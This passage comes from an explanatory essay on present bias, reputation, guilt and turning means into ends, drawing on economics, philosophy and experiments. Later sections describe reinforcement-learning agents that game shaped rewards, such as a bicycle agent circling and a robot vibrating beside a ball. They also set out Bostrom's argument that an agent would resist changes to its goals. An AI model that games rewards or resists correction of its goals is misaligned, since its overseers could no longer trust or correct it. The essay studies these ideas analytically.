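βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1

The fraction on the right is his gain from cheating once divided by his resulting loss on each later job. Without present bias, he needs a δ of at least 0.5 to stay honest. With a β of 0.75, he needs about 0.57.

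When δ is between those two figures, he neglects his reputation. If δ is 0.55, for example, he values the lost trust at 2.44 in his long-run view, more than the 2 he gains by cheating, so when he makes the promise he means to keep it. But on the day he buys the materials, he values the lost trust at only 1.83, so he buys the cheap ones. If δ is below 0.5, he may still be wrong to cheat, but he isn't neglecting a means to his own ends.

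Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, combine the two numbers into one effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). In the builder's case, this factor has to reach one half. They prove that in exchanges of this kind a higher β or δ makes honesty easier to sustain, though this doesn't hold for every repeated game.

In the builder's calculation, the landlord always notices a bad job and never forgives it. If she notices only half the time, the expected loss is half as large, so βδ/(1 − δ) has to reach 2 instead of 1. If she always notices but trusts him again after two bad jobs, the condition becomes β(δ + δ²) ≥ 1. The table shows the lowest δ at which he stays honest.

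| What the landlord does | No present bias | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Always notices, never forgives | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Notices half the time, never forgives | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Always notices, forgives after two jobs | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Present bias makes the most difference in the last row. A forgiving landlord's punishment ends soon, so a builder has to be only a little more patient than before without present bias, but much more patient with it. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) also finds, in theory and in simulations, that present bias makes it harder to keep up cooperation between partners who forgive, but has little effect if one lapse ends cooperation for good.

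### Guilt as an immediate cost

The economist Robert Frank proposed that moral emotions help people keep promises they would otherwise break under temptation. He set out the idea in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) and in the book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). The reward for cheating comes now and the punishment later, so a feeling that hurts now can offset the reward. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank sees such feelings as settling the conflict between expediency and prudence in favour of prudence.

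Suppose the builder has a δ of 0.5 and a β of 0.75. Cheating gains him 2, and the lost trust feels like 1.5. If cheating also makes him feel guilty at once, guilt worth 0.5 is just enough to keep him honest. If the landlord notices only half the time, the lost trust feels like 0.75, and he needs guilt worth 1.25. Unlike the loss of trust, guilt doesn't depend on her noticing. But he has to feel it when he cheats, because his present bias would also shrink guilt he expected to feel only next week.

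A sense of honour can work in the same way, if the builder would be ashamed to be a man who breaks his word. Anger, by contrast, makes people punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it, as Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. A calm landlord might take the builder back because he is cheaper than his rivals, and the table shows that this would make him more likely to cheat. If he knows that she would be too angry to take him back, he has more reason to be honest. Collins adds that these emotions matter most for people who discount the future heavily.

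Frank also argues that visible honesty attracts partners. If a job is so far from home that nobody could trace bad work back to the builder, a man who only calculates his own gain would cheat, and a customer who knows this won't hire him. A man who would feel too guilty to cheat gives up the extra 2, but he gets the job if the customer can see what he is like. So Frank thinks a person can benefit from being known to blush when he lies, even though each blush is embarrassing.

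The signs are useful only if they are hard to fake. If anyone could blush at will, blushing would prove nothing. Frank argues that some signs are hard to control and that people can look for them, though looking takes effort. Suppose a customer gets 3 from an honest stranger and 0 from a cheat, and checking carefully enough to avoid cheats reduces her gain by 0.5. Checking leaves her with 2.5. Trusting everyone gives her, on average, 3 times the share of people who are honest, which is more than 2.5 only if more than five people in six are honest. Above that share nobody bothers to check, so cheats do well and become more common until the share falls below five in six, when people start checking and cheats do badly. On this account, honest people and cheats can coexist indefinitely.

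A long clean record is also evidence of a person's motives. If someone without guilt would usually give in to some temptation sooner or later, a person who has dealt fairly for twenty years is probably restrained by more than prudence. This argument is weaker for people who have rarely had a chance to cheat.

Frank's theory explains how guilt could benefit the person who feels it, but it doesn't show that guilt evolved for this reason or that people who feel more of it do better in life. Ramsey and Deem point out in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* that it is easy to imagine a person thriving because he feels no guilt. They think Frank's theory has merit but doesn't solve that puzzle.

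### Do impatient people cheat more?

Experimenters usually study honesty with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player who cheats today can lose the other's cooperation later.

*Delay Discounting and Performance on the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Harris and Madden, 2002) examines whether people who steeply discount delayed money also cheat more. In a short summary with the same title, Harris (2001) describes 35 people who chose between immediate and delayed sums of money, then played 40 rounds against a computer. The computer used *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Steeper discounters cheated more often, with a correlation of 0.415. This is fairly strong for so small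 a study, but it leaves more than four fifths of the differences in cheating unexplained.

It is also odd that there was any link, because the rounds took place in a single sitting, so even a very impatient person had little reason to discount the next one. Impatience about money may go together with some other trait, such as a tendency to answer without thinking ahead. Experimenters have to vary the delay to find out whether delay itself makes players cheat.

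Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with 16 blue jays in pairs. One bird in each pair chose freely between two perches, while the other could only hop to the perch that a computer lit up. The free bird got four food pellets if both cooperated, six if it cheated a cooperating partner, and two if both cheated. It faced the same trade-off as the builder, gaining two pellets by cheating and losing two in each later round of mutual cheating.

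The partner either always cheated or played tit-for-tat. In some conditions the birds got their food after every round. In others the food collected in a transparent box, where they could see it but not eat it until four rounds had passed, so cheating no longer brought food sooner. Each bird made about a thousand free choices in each condition. Cooperation stayed high only when the partner played tit-for-tat and the food collected in the box. When the partner played tit-for-tat but the birds could eat after each round, three of the eight kept cooperating and the other five gradually stopped.

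This may explain why animals so rarely cooperate in such games. In Green, Price and Hamburger's *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon*, pigeons generally cheated even against tit-for-tat, and Bautista and Martín found that coal tits failed to cooperate even in a milder version of the game. Stephens and colleagues cite estimates that, for animals, the first second of waiting may halve the value of food. People are much more patient, so the results with jays show that impatience can destroy cooperation, but not that it often does so among people.

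The closest human experiment is in Kim's *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (2023). People played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in one session, but Kim spread the payments for each round over weeks or months. An earlier version, in Kim's dissertation, *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* (2017), gives detailed results for 226 students. Each played 20 games, with a 75 percent chance of another round after every round. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round.

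| When the payments arrived | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, starting the same day | 67% | 84% |
| Monthly, starting the same day | 74% | 68% |
| Monthly, starting a month later | 79% | 90% |

By the last game, students cooperated more when the payments came closer together. They also cooperated more when the first payment was a month away, which should remove present bias. Both differences were statistically significant, and the published article also reports both effects.

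The reasons are less clear. By one calculation, cooperation was worthwhile for students who valued next month's money at about 44 percent of today's or more. On average they valued it at 87 percent, so cooperation could pay on any of the three schedules. They also showed no present bias, on average, about money over a month, yet postponing the first payment raised cooperation by 22 percentage points. Kim suggests that the schedule may have changed what students expected of each other. A student who thinks her partner will find it hard to resist money today has a reason to cheat first, however patient she is herself.

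Differences between individuals gave little support to the theory. Kim measured each student's patience and present bias and found no robust link with cooperation. In a separate online study, people played one round a week and were paid as they went. Those with more present bias cooperated less, but ordinary patience made no difference. Temptation is unlikely to explain this, because cheating a cooperative partner gained a player only 2 cents, while mutual cheating cost each player 23 cents a week. Fear of being cheated seems a likelier reason, because a cooperative player whose partner cheated got 36 cents less that week.

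Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that fear by having people play against a computer. Players knew it would cooperate until they cheated and never again after that. They got 120 points for cheating, 75 for cooperating and 30 once cooperation had ended, so cooperating earned more than cheating if the chance of another round was above 0.5, as in the builder's case.

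Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice every time. When the chance of another round was 0.7, players cheated on about a quarter of first moves. When it was 0.4, and cheating paid better, they still cooperated on more than half. Some players cooperated for a while and then cheated when they guessed that the game was about to end, although the chance of another round never changed. More than half went back to cooperating at least once after they had lost the computer's trust for good.

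More patient people were more likely to cooperate at the start, but only among those who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking. Duffy and colleagues propose that people who can't figure out the best strategy in the game fall back on what usually works in ordinary life. This could also explain the correlation in Harris's study, where patience shouldn't have mattered. The proposal fits the earlier evidence that difficulty with a calculation can look like impatience.

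Differences in patience can even be useful. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024) had people play games that rewarded both players for coordinating. When one player was more impatient, pairs tended to give that player the higher payoff first, and even a small difference in patience reduced coordination failures. Similarly, a landlord might keep an impatient builder honest by paying him more of his fee early, as long as she withholds enough to make cheating unattractive.

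### Reputation in ordinary life

None of these experiments shows how often people neglect their reputations outside the laboratory, which would be hard to measure. A researcher would need to know what a person gained by breaking a promise, how likely he was to be found out, and how much later trust was worth to him. Scandals are a poor guide because they leave out everyone who cheated and got away with it. Even someone who lost his business after committing fraud may have taken a risk that was worthwhile by his own standards.

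The builder's condition is easier to meet when his jobs are closer together. Suppose that a year's delay leaves a benefit 90 percent of its value and that he is certain to be hired again. Without present bias, honesty is better for him if his jobs are less than about 6.6 years apart. With a β of 0.75, they must be less than about 5.3 years apart. If he works for the landlord every month, the lost trust feels like a loss of about 170 even with that bias, compared with a gain of 2 from cheating. He would cheat only if he thought his chance of being caught was below about 1.2 percent.

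So present bias alone poorly explains why people deceive colleagues they see every week. They may underestimate the chance of discovery or not think about it at all. Small lapses can also add up unnoticed, as single cigarettes do. A man who is often ten minutes late may come to seem unreliable to his friends without ever deciding that punctuality wasn't worth the trouble.

People can also care too much about what others think. In experiments, they give up money to improve other people's opinion of them. That makes sense if they want to be liked for its own sake. But a new doctor who hides her doubts from colleagues to avoid looking incompetent may harm her patients and, eventually, the career she wanted to protect. Guilt can also be excessive, as when someone spends an evening worrying about a late reply that nobody noticed.

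Present bias can push people in this direction too, because approval often comes at once. Suppose a colleague asks a woman to help him move house next month. His thanks are worth 2 to her now. Later she will lose a Saturday, which she values at 5, and gain his lasting goodwill, worth 2.5. By her long-run view she should refuse, because she would lose 0.5 overall. But with a β of 0.75, the later net loss of 2.5 feels like only about 1.9, so she agrees. When the Saturday comes, she has already had his thanks and may be tempted to cancel. If she does, she will have agreed too readily to win his approval and then damaged his trust.

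## Turning a means into an end on purpose

Mill and Allport described how a means can turn into an end by accident. Some writers recommend making this happen on purpose. They argue that people who want a goal to last should learn to value the means to it as ends in themselves.

The present-biased runner shows why someone might want to turn a means into an end. The later benefit of 8 feels like 6 to her, which is less than the effort of 7, but she will go if she gets pleasure worth more than 1 from the run itself.

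The danger is that the pleasure doesn't depend on the benefit. Suppose she comes to love running so much that each run is worth 10 at the time. Then her knee wears out, and each run now causes harm worth 3.6 later. In her long-run view, each run leaves her worse off by 0.6. But on the day, the harm feels like only 2.7, so the run seems worth +0.3 and she goes. Her love of running used to offset her present bias, but now both lead her to keep running despite the harm.

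### The musician who forgets about fame

In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues for the method with the example of a young woman who wants to be a rock star for the fame, money and lifestyle. In her world success depends only on merit, so she has to make very good music. While music is only a means to her, she schedules her sitar practice, cuts corners and writes trite songs. Once it becomes an end, she plays in every spare hour and her songs become moving. Soares concludes that she should make music an end in order to become a star.

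Soares uses "terminal goals" to mean actions that feel like ends, such as the things people do in their free time without needing a reason. He distinguishes these from the considered values in a utility function, which he doubts he has. So he mainly proposes increasing intrinsic motivation. The musician can still want fame, as long as she isn't thinking about it while she plays.

Soares has another argument that would apply to ends in the full sense. In it, a powerful being offers to achieve one of a person's goals for her if she gives up that goal and adopts an unrelated one that will take her less time. If the old goal would have taken 1,000 hours and the new one takes 600, she gets what she wanted and has 400 hours left for her other goals.

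This works only because Soares assumes that the person doesn't care what happens after she reaches a goal. Few ends are like that. Someone who wants to be healthy also wants to stay healthy, and if she stopped caring about her health on the day she got fit, she probably wouldn't stay fit for long.

The musician might play even better if she didn't want to be a star, but then she might turn down a record contract. Soares suggests that she keep her goals in separate mental compartments, treating music as an end in one and as a means in the other. He did something similar with beliefs. While studying, he told himself that his willpower never ran out, although he believed that it did. But if good music stopped leading to fame, this separation would make the musician slower to notice while she was treating music as an end.

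Soares now disclaims the essay in a note at the top. He attributes it to a lack of skill at keeping what was good in these techniques and discarding the rest, and adds that people can get all the same benefits without deceiving themselves. He therefore no longer recommends self-deception, but he hasn't withdrawn the claim that people work harder at what they love.

Soares gave little evidence for that claim. The musician is imaginary, and Soares wrote at the time that he had largely avoided changing his own goals in this way. He mentions a friend who worked to give money away and wondered whether to make doing well at work an end in itself, but he doesn't say what came of it. The studies in which enjoyment predicted who kept their resolutions are better evidence, though they don't show that people can come to love something by deciding to.

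The essay *The AI alignment problem*, much of which is about human plans, goes further. It argues that anyone who wants something as a means can easily lose out to someone who wants it as an end. For example, a student whose ultimate goal is to be a lawyer will probably do better at becoming one than a student who sees the law as a step towards something else. That may be true, but it compares only how well they do in law. If the second student wants a good life, she may be right to put less into her career. The same essay describes people who spend their lives succeeding in a prestigious profession and then aren't sure why they wanted to.

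### Habits in place of calculations

Another version of the proposal is to value a character trait instead of an activity. *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* describes how its writer couldn't answer when friends asked about terminal goals, but knew very well what kind of person to become. Someone who thinks of herself as loyal can decide what to do when she is tired or rushed, without tracing every consequence. Loyalty had kept the writer in jobs and friendships that didn't look ideal, but leaving them would also have weakened the habit of loyalty. One reader adds the example of helping a friend move heavy furniture, even though the friend was a sponger, because the reader wanted to stay the kind of person who helps.

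A habit can work better than judging each case, even though the habit is sometimes wrong. Suppose that helping a friend is the right choice nine times out of ten. Someone who always helps is right 90 percent of the time. Someone who decides case by case, on evenings when she is tired and would rather stay at home, might be right only 80 percent of the time. She does better with the habit if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if the habit's rare mistakes are much worse, such as helping a friend commit a robbery.

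The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of morality around this division of labour. At one level, people act on simple principles they have trained themselves to follow. At the other, they think critically about consequences, mainly to decide which principles to have and what to do when two conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses, who could work out every case and would need no habits. Human beings do better to acquire the habits the archangel would choose for them.

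Unlike Soares's compartments, Hare's two levels don't require any false beliefs. A loyal person can know why loyalty is worth having and still not think about those reasons when a friend calls. The weak point is the move between levels, because she will be most tempted to think critically about loyalty when it is inconvenient, much as the runner is most tempted to reconsider her resolution at six in the morning.

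### Love with a condition attached

The idea that people can get more of something by not aiming at it is much older. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler argued that people enjoy things like food and friendship because they want the things themselves, so someone who wanted only pleasure would have little to enjoy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick wrote that people who pursue pleasure too single-mindedly get less of it, and called this the paradox of hedonism.

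In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) calls this paradox practical rather than logical. A man whose only ultimate end is his own happiness may notice that people who care about other things are happier than he is. He can learn to care about his wife for her own sake while knowing how much happiness this brings him. He may also know that he would consider ending the marriage if it made him miserable for long enough.

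Railton thinks a similar answer can help consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. He imagines John, a model husband, who explains that he looks after his wife Anne because he knows her needs better than anyone else and so is well placed to help. Anne might reasonably be hurt. A more sophisticated consequentialist would look after her out of love, without calculating, but he would want to change even that motive if it no longer led to the best results.

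One might object that nothing he values on such a condition is really an end. Railton replies that someone can be committed to an end without putting it above everything else. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since at most one of them could come first in a conflict. As he puts it, "strength is not the same as structure". Someone is committed to Anne as an end if "it's Anne" is enough of a reason by itself.

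This doesn't satisfy Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*. She imagines two friends from hostile religious camps, whose friendship provokes violence. If ending the friendship would do more good overall, a friend who is a consequentialist must think that she has no moral reason to hesitate, and that her loss would be personal and would not count morally. But loving a friend as an end means treating her as irreplaceable. Kapur accepts that such conflicts may be rare enough for one person to live with both attitudes, but she objects that the attitudes contradict each other.

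Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, also blame the condition rather than the motive. People distinguish kinds of relationship partly by what would end them, so a man who acts from love may still have the wrong kind of relationship if he would leave once it stopped doing the most good. Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, answers that someone who dropped her friends whenever they stopped being the best use of her time wouldn't have real friends. If real friendship is worth having, she should apply the condition to her general disposition to be a friend, not to each friendship. She would stand by a friend even when leaving would do more good. This protects the friend much better, though her disposition is still subject to the condition.

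For a person's own goals, the answer seems to depend on whether the person would still want them if the condition failed. Suppose the runner learns that running no longer helps her health. If her wish to run disappears, as the wish for penicillin would, running was only a means. If she still longs to run and gives it up with regret, running was an end, but another end outweighed it. Kapur's objection is also weaker here, because a sitar, unlike a friend, can't be hurt to learn that someone's love is conditional.

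But the regret shows that the more completely a means has become an end, the harder it is to give up when the condition fails.

### Why creatures want food

Evolution has produced many creatures that want the means to reproduction as ends in themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food and sex when natural selection favors only successful descendants. They show that a creature that fully understood the world would do best if it wanted only descendants. Wanting food for its own sake helps only a creature that makes mistakes about cause and effect.

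In one of their examples, an animal can take a risk to get food. If it does, its chance of surviving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it judges that chance correctly. If it goes without, its chance is always one third, but it doesn't know this and in effect guesses a number between 0 and 1 at random. An animal that wants only to survive goes for the food whenever its chance of surviving if it does so is higher than its guess. A second animal also values eating for its own sake, a third as much as surviving, so it adds a third to that chance before comparing. In this example, valuing eating by exactly that much gives the animal the best chance of survival.

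The first row of the table shows how often each animal survives. In the second row, going hungry is much safer, but the animals that guess do so as they did before.

| Chance of surviving without the food | Wants only to survive | Also wants food | Wants only to survive and knows the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 50.0% | 52.5% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 65.1% | 90.5% |

In the first row, the desire for food partly makes up for the animal's ignorance. In the second, the same desire lowers the animal's chance of survival by 13 percentage points.

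Samuelson and Swinkels also work out how strong such a want should be. Let *e* be the animal's estimate of how much eating adds to its chance of survival, and *y* the value of eating for its own sake, compared with 1 for surviving. The animal eats when *y* + *e* is above 0. The best *y* satisfies

E(true difference | e = −y) = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating really makes no difference on average. So the want for food should correct the animal's mistakes in close cases, and needn't reflect how valuable food is. People need no separate want for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. But the urge to blink is almost irresistible, presumably because people hardly ever have good reason to think they should stop.

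Better knowledge would work better than direct wants, but it is much harder to evolve. A mutation can make carrots taste slightly better, whereas a brain that understood vitamin A would need an enormous amount of built-in information. In a footnote, Samuelson and Swinkels credit Robson (2001) with another reason for direct wants, which is that people have to learn which foods are good where they live. Wanting certain nutrients lets them learn from every meal, whereas judging foods only by how many descendants they had would give them far too few results to learn from.

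Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes human values as the many fragments of this one evolutionary "purpose". The sweet tooth is the standard example of how these values can go wrong. A liking for sugar led people to calories when calories were scarce. It now leads them to sweets, and learning this doesn't make people like sugar any less.

The same is true of a want that someone creates on purpose. A musician who has come to love music and no longer cares about fame has no reason to give up music when it stops making her famous. If she still wants fame, she has to keep it in mind as a separate end.

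### Rewards that can't mislead

Programmers face a similar problem in *reinforcement learning*, where a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may take a very long time to find it, so programmers often add rewards for steps along the way.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because it collected the reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a soccer-playing robot that learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate because its designers had rewarded it for touching the ball.

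Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact condition under which extra rewards can't mislead a program in this way. The designer first gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close it is to the goal. For each step from a state s to a state s′, the program then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

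where γ is the program's discount factor. With γ = 1, the extra reward is just the change in potential. The program gains by making progress and loses the same amount by undoing it.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the idea with a bicycle that can ride round a loop. Here is a loop of three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6:

| Step | Reward for progress only | Reward by the formula |
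|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole loop | +6 | 0 |

If every step also subtracts 1 from the program's reward, a lap still adds 3 overall under the first scheme, so the program can get more reward by circling for long enough than by reaching the goal. Under the formula, a lap subtracts 3 overall, so going round again only lowers the total.

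The extra rewards also cancel when γ is below 1. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second comes one period later, so it is worth γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the start, and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Over a long enough route, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends only on where the program starts, so the extra rewards change the value of every plan by the same amount and the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward preserves the best plan in every task, so a designer who uses another kind has to know something more about the task.

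A safe reward may still be useless. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that how much the rewards help depends partly on the program's initial estimates of future reward. The ideal potential of a state is its true long-run value, because then even a program that looks only one step ahead will choose correctly.

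This theorem is about learning programs and is only an analogy for people, but it helps explain what is risky about loving a means. Suppose someone could give the runner a reward of 8 after each run, as an advance on the health benefit, and take it back when the benefit of 8 arrived. The run would be worth 8 − 7 = +1 on the day. The later benefit and the repayment would cancel, leaving nothing for her present bias to shrink.

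Now suppose running stops doing her any good, but she still has to repay the advance. The repayment feels like 6, so the run is worth 1 − 6 = −5, and she stays at home. If she instead had a love of running worth 8, the run would still be worth +1, because a pleasure is an advance that she never has to repay. That is fine if pleasure is one of her ends, but if she wanted only health, the pleasure would keep her running after it had stopped helping.

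*Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2016) tested the formula on people. The researchers recruited 250 players online for a game about flying a plane between six cities. Each flight gained or lost points, and the only profitable route included a flight that lost 70 points. For three of the four groups, the researchers changed the points that players saw, but judged everyone by the original points.

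| Extra rewards | Median score per round |
|---|---|
| None | −18.75 |
| For progress towards the most profitable city only | −21.25 |
| By the formula, with rough potentials | −5.00 |
| By the formula, with exact potentials | +5.00 |

Players rewarded only for progress tended to fly around a loop of three cities, on which they won 140 points and lost 140. In one of those cities, they chose the right flight less often as they gained experience.

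The experiment suggests that a bad reward scheme can lead people in circles too. But the players only had to read numbers off a screen, so it provides little evidence about whether people can change what they enjoy. Exact potentials are also hard to find, because the designer has to solve the problem first. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2020) note in *Optimal to-do list gamification* that standard methods for calculating the right number of points for ordinary to-do lists soon become unworkable as projects and tasks multiply, and they propose a faster method.

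A simpler lesson is to reward progress only if setbacks are penalized as well. Someone who gives himself $10 for each kilo he loses, with no penalty for regaining it, can collect $200 a year by losing and regaining the same five kilos four times. If he also pays back $10 for each kilo he regains, he earns nothing overall.

### When the method is safe

The pleasure people take in a means doesn't shrink when the means stops working, so turning a means into an end is safest when the means is likely to keep working. Exercise is a good candidate because it usually stays good for a person for decades. Music is a worse candidate when the goal is fame, because tastes change. Earning money is risky in another way, because people can go on loving money after they stop needing it, as Mill's miser does.

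Even a stable link can break, so the runner should check it occasionally. Suppose running has a 5 percent chance each year of becoming bad for her, that it would then do 40 units of harm a year, and that each check takes 2 units of effort. If she checks once a year, she will discover the problem after six months on average. Her expected yearly loss is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 from late discovery plus 2 from the check, or 3 in total. Checking every five years would raise the total to 5.4, and checking every month would raise it to about 24. Constant checking could also spoil her love of running. Railton observes that people don't keep reassessing the commitments that bring them the deepest satisfaction.

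She shouldn't be the only judge, though, because once her knee starts to hurt, she will want to believe it's nothing serious. She would do better to ask a doctor, and to decide while she is still healthy which findings would make her stop.

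## Choosing goals that survive a change of mind

The runner's plan can fail because running stops improving her health or because she stops caring about her health. Similarly, a woman of twenty-five might give up her evenings for fifteen years to become a partner in a law firm. She might choose her means well and succeed, but find that she no longer has that goal and would rather paint.

### How much people expect to change

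In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied whether people see such changes coming. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

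This belief affected what people would pay. On average, they offered $129 for a ticket to see their current favourite musician in ten years, while others offered only $80 to see their favourite musician from ten years ago perform within the week. If tastes fade as much in the next decade as in the last, the first group offered too much. In a report carried by the American public radio station WFDD, Gilbert says that change slows with age, but less than people expect.

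Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves. If fifty-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at forty, the study would find the same gap as if forty-year-olds underestimate how much they will change. A better study would record people's predictions and then measure how much the same people had changed ten years later.

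Some evidence suggests that memory is part of the explanation. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British people expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, but Chinese people expected about as much change as they remembered. The British also felt further away from their past selves, and people seem to use that feeling to judge how much they have changed.

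Expecting little change can also be correct. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that people aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but did not expect to become even more open. Their expectation fits earlier research, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age.

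But an average can stay level while half the people in a group become more open and half become less so. People's goals can also change while their personalities don't, as when someone loses interest in money but remains just as outgoing. So it is uncertain how badly people underestimate changes in what they want. For planning, it may be enough to know that some change is likely. A person whose goals have changed over the past ten years has a reason to expect them to change again over the next ten.

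### Means that serve many ends

One way to prepare is to invest in means that will be useful whatever one comes to want. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called such things *primary goods*. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He also counted health and intelligence as natural primary goods, over which society has less direct control. Rawls wanted to know what a fair society should distribute among people with different aims. Someone who doesn't know what she will want in twenty years faces a similar problem when she provides for her later self.

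Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about artificial agents, lists means that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations:

- staying in existence;
- keeping the same final goals;
- better reasoning and more knowledge;
- better technology;
- more resources.

His *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue such means. It doesn't imply that an agent feels drawn to them. Filing a tax return helps people with most of their ends, but nobody has a drive to do it.

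Bostrom also gives exceptions that apply to people. Someone who can get reliable expert advice has less need to learn a subject herself. Hand weavers had good reason to oppose mechanical looms, which made cloth more efficiently but threatened to make their skills worthless.

Critics think the instrumental convergence thesis claims too much. The philosopher Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which options it would be more likely than chance to pick. The agent tends to preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later, but it has no general tendency to pursue most of the other means on Bostrom's list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and that existing accounts don't support the thesis. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*,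 doubts that anyone has defined the idea clearly enough to predict what AI systems will do.

A person planning her own life can rely on a much weaker claim. Health only has to serve the few ends she might plausibly come to have, rather than almost every possible end.

Suppose a student thinks that at forty she will care most about music, raising a family or travel, each with a one-in-three chance. She can put her effort into either a music degree or her health.

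| Means | If she wants music | If she wants a family | If she wants to travel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music degree | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Health | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The degree would do more for her than health if she still wants music, but health is the better investment on average. The degree would be better only if her chance of still wanting music were above one half. If she wrongly puts that chance at 70 percent, she will expect the degree to be worth 7 and choose it. So if people underestimate how much their ends will change, they will tend to choose means that are too specialised.

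She might also wait until she knows what she wants. Suppose each of the three ends has its own specialised means, worth 10 if she starts now but only 6 if she starts then. By waiting, she gets 6 whichever end she turns out to have, which is better than the 5 from health. But waiting works poorly for a skill such as the violin, which people usually need to start learning as children.

Means that serve many ends also have a psychological drawback. In experiments published in 2007, Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski found that people think a means is less effective for a goal when they believe it serves other goals too. They call this *dilution*. For example, people who had used a pen's built-in laser pointer were less likely to choose that pen later when they only needed to write.

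Dilution could change the student's choice. If she values health at only 3 for each end because she thinks of it as useful for everything, its average falls to 3 and the music degree looks slightly better. That would be a mistake, because exercise doesn't help her heart any less when it also helps her sleep. But it is sometimes reasonable to suspect that something with many uses is less effective at each, since a tool with six functions often performs each one worse than a tool made only for that function.

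It can also be hard to know when to stop saving. Someone saving for a house knows when she has enough, but someone saving for whatever she may want later can always save more, like the people who earned more chocolate than they could eat. Bostrom describes an artificial agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to recheck its work repeatedly, as long as it had nothing better to do. A person nearly always has something better to do, so she should compare another year of saving with what else she could do with the money.

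### Binding one's later self

A different strategy is *goal preservation*, which means acting now to keep one's present ends from changing later. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, and so has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reasoning doesn't apply to means, which an intelligent agent should change whenever it learns something relevant.

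Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates the argument with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Someone prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is considering this, its goal is still paperclips, so it chooses whichever goal would lead to more of them. Usually that is its current goal. But if a more powerful machine orders it to change its goal, and obeying would lead to more paperclips than resisting, it should obey.

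Bostrom lists four other reasons an agent might change its own final goals:

- *To gain trust.* Others may refuse to deal with an agent unless they can see that it values keeping its word for its own sake. Frank made a similar argument about guilt.
- *To satisfy other people's wishes, or to frustrate them.* A man might try to come to love gardening because his wife would like him to.
- *To become a certain kind of agent.* Someone may want to be a person whom compassion moves.
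- *To save memory.* If part of an agent's goals takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent may do better without it.

People often seem content to let their ends change. Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what their ends are. But they also knowingly accept real changes in their ends. A man who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps he already wants to be someone who loves a child, or to experience being a parent, which involves loving one.

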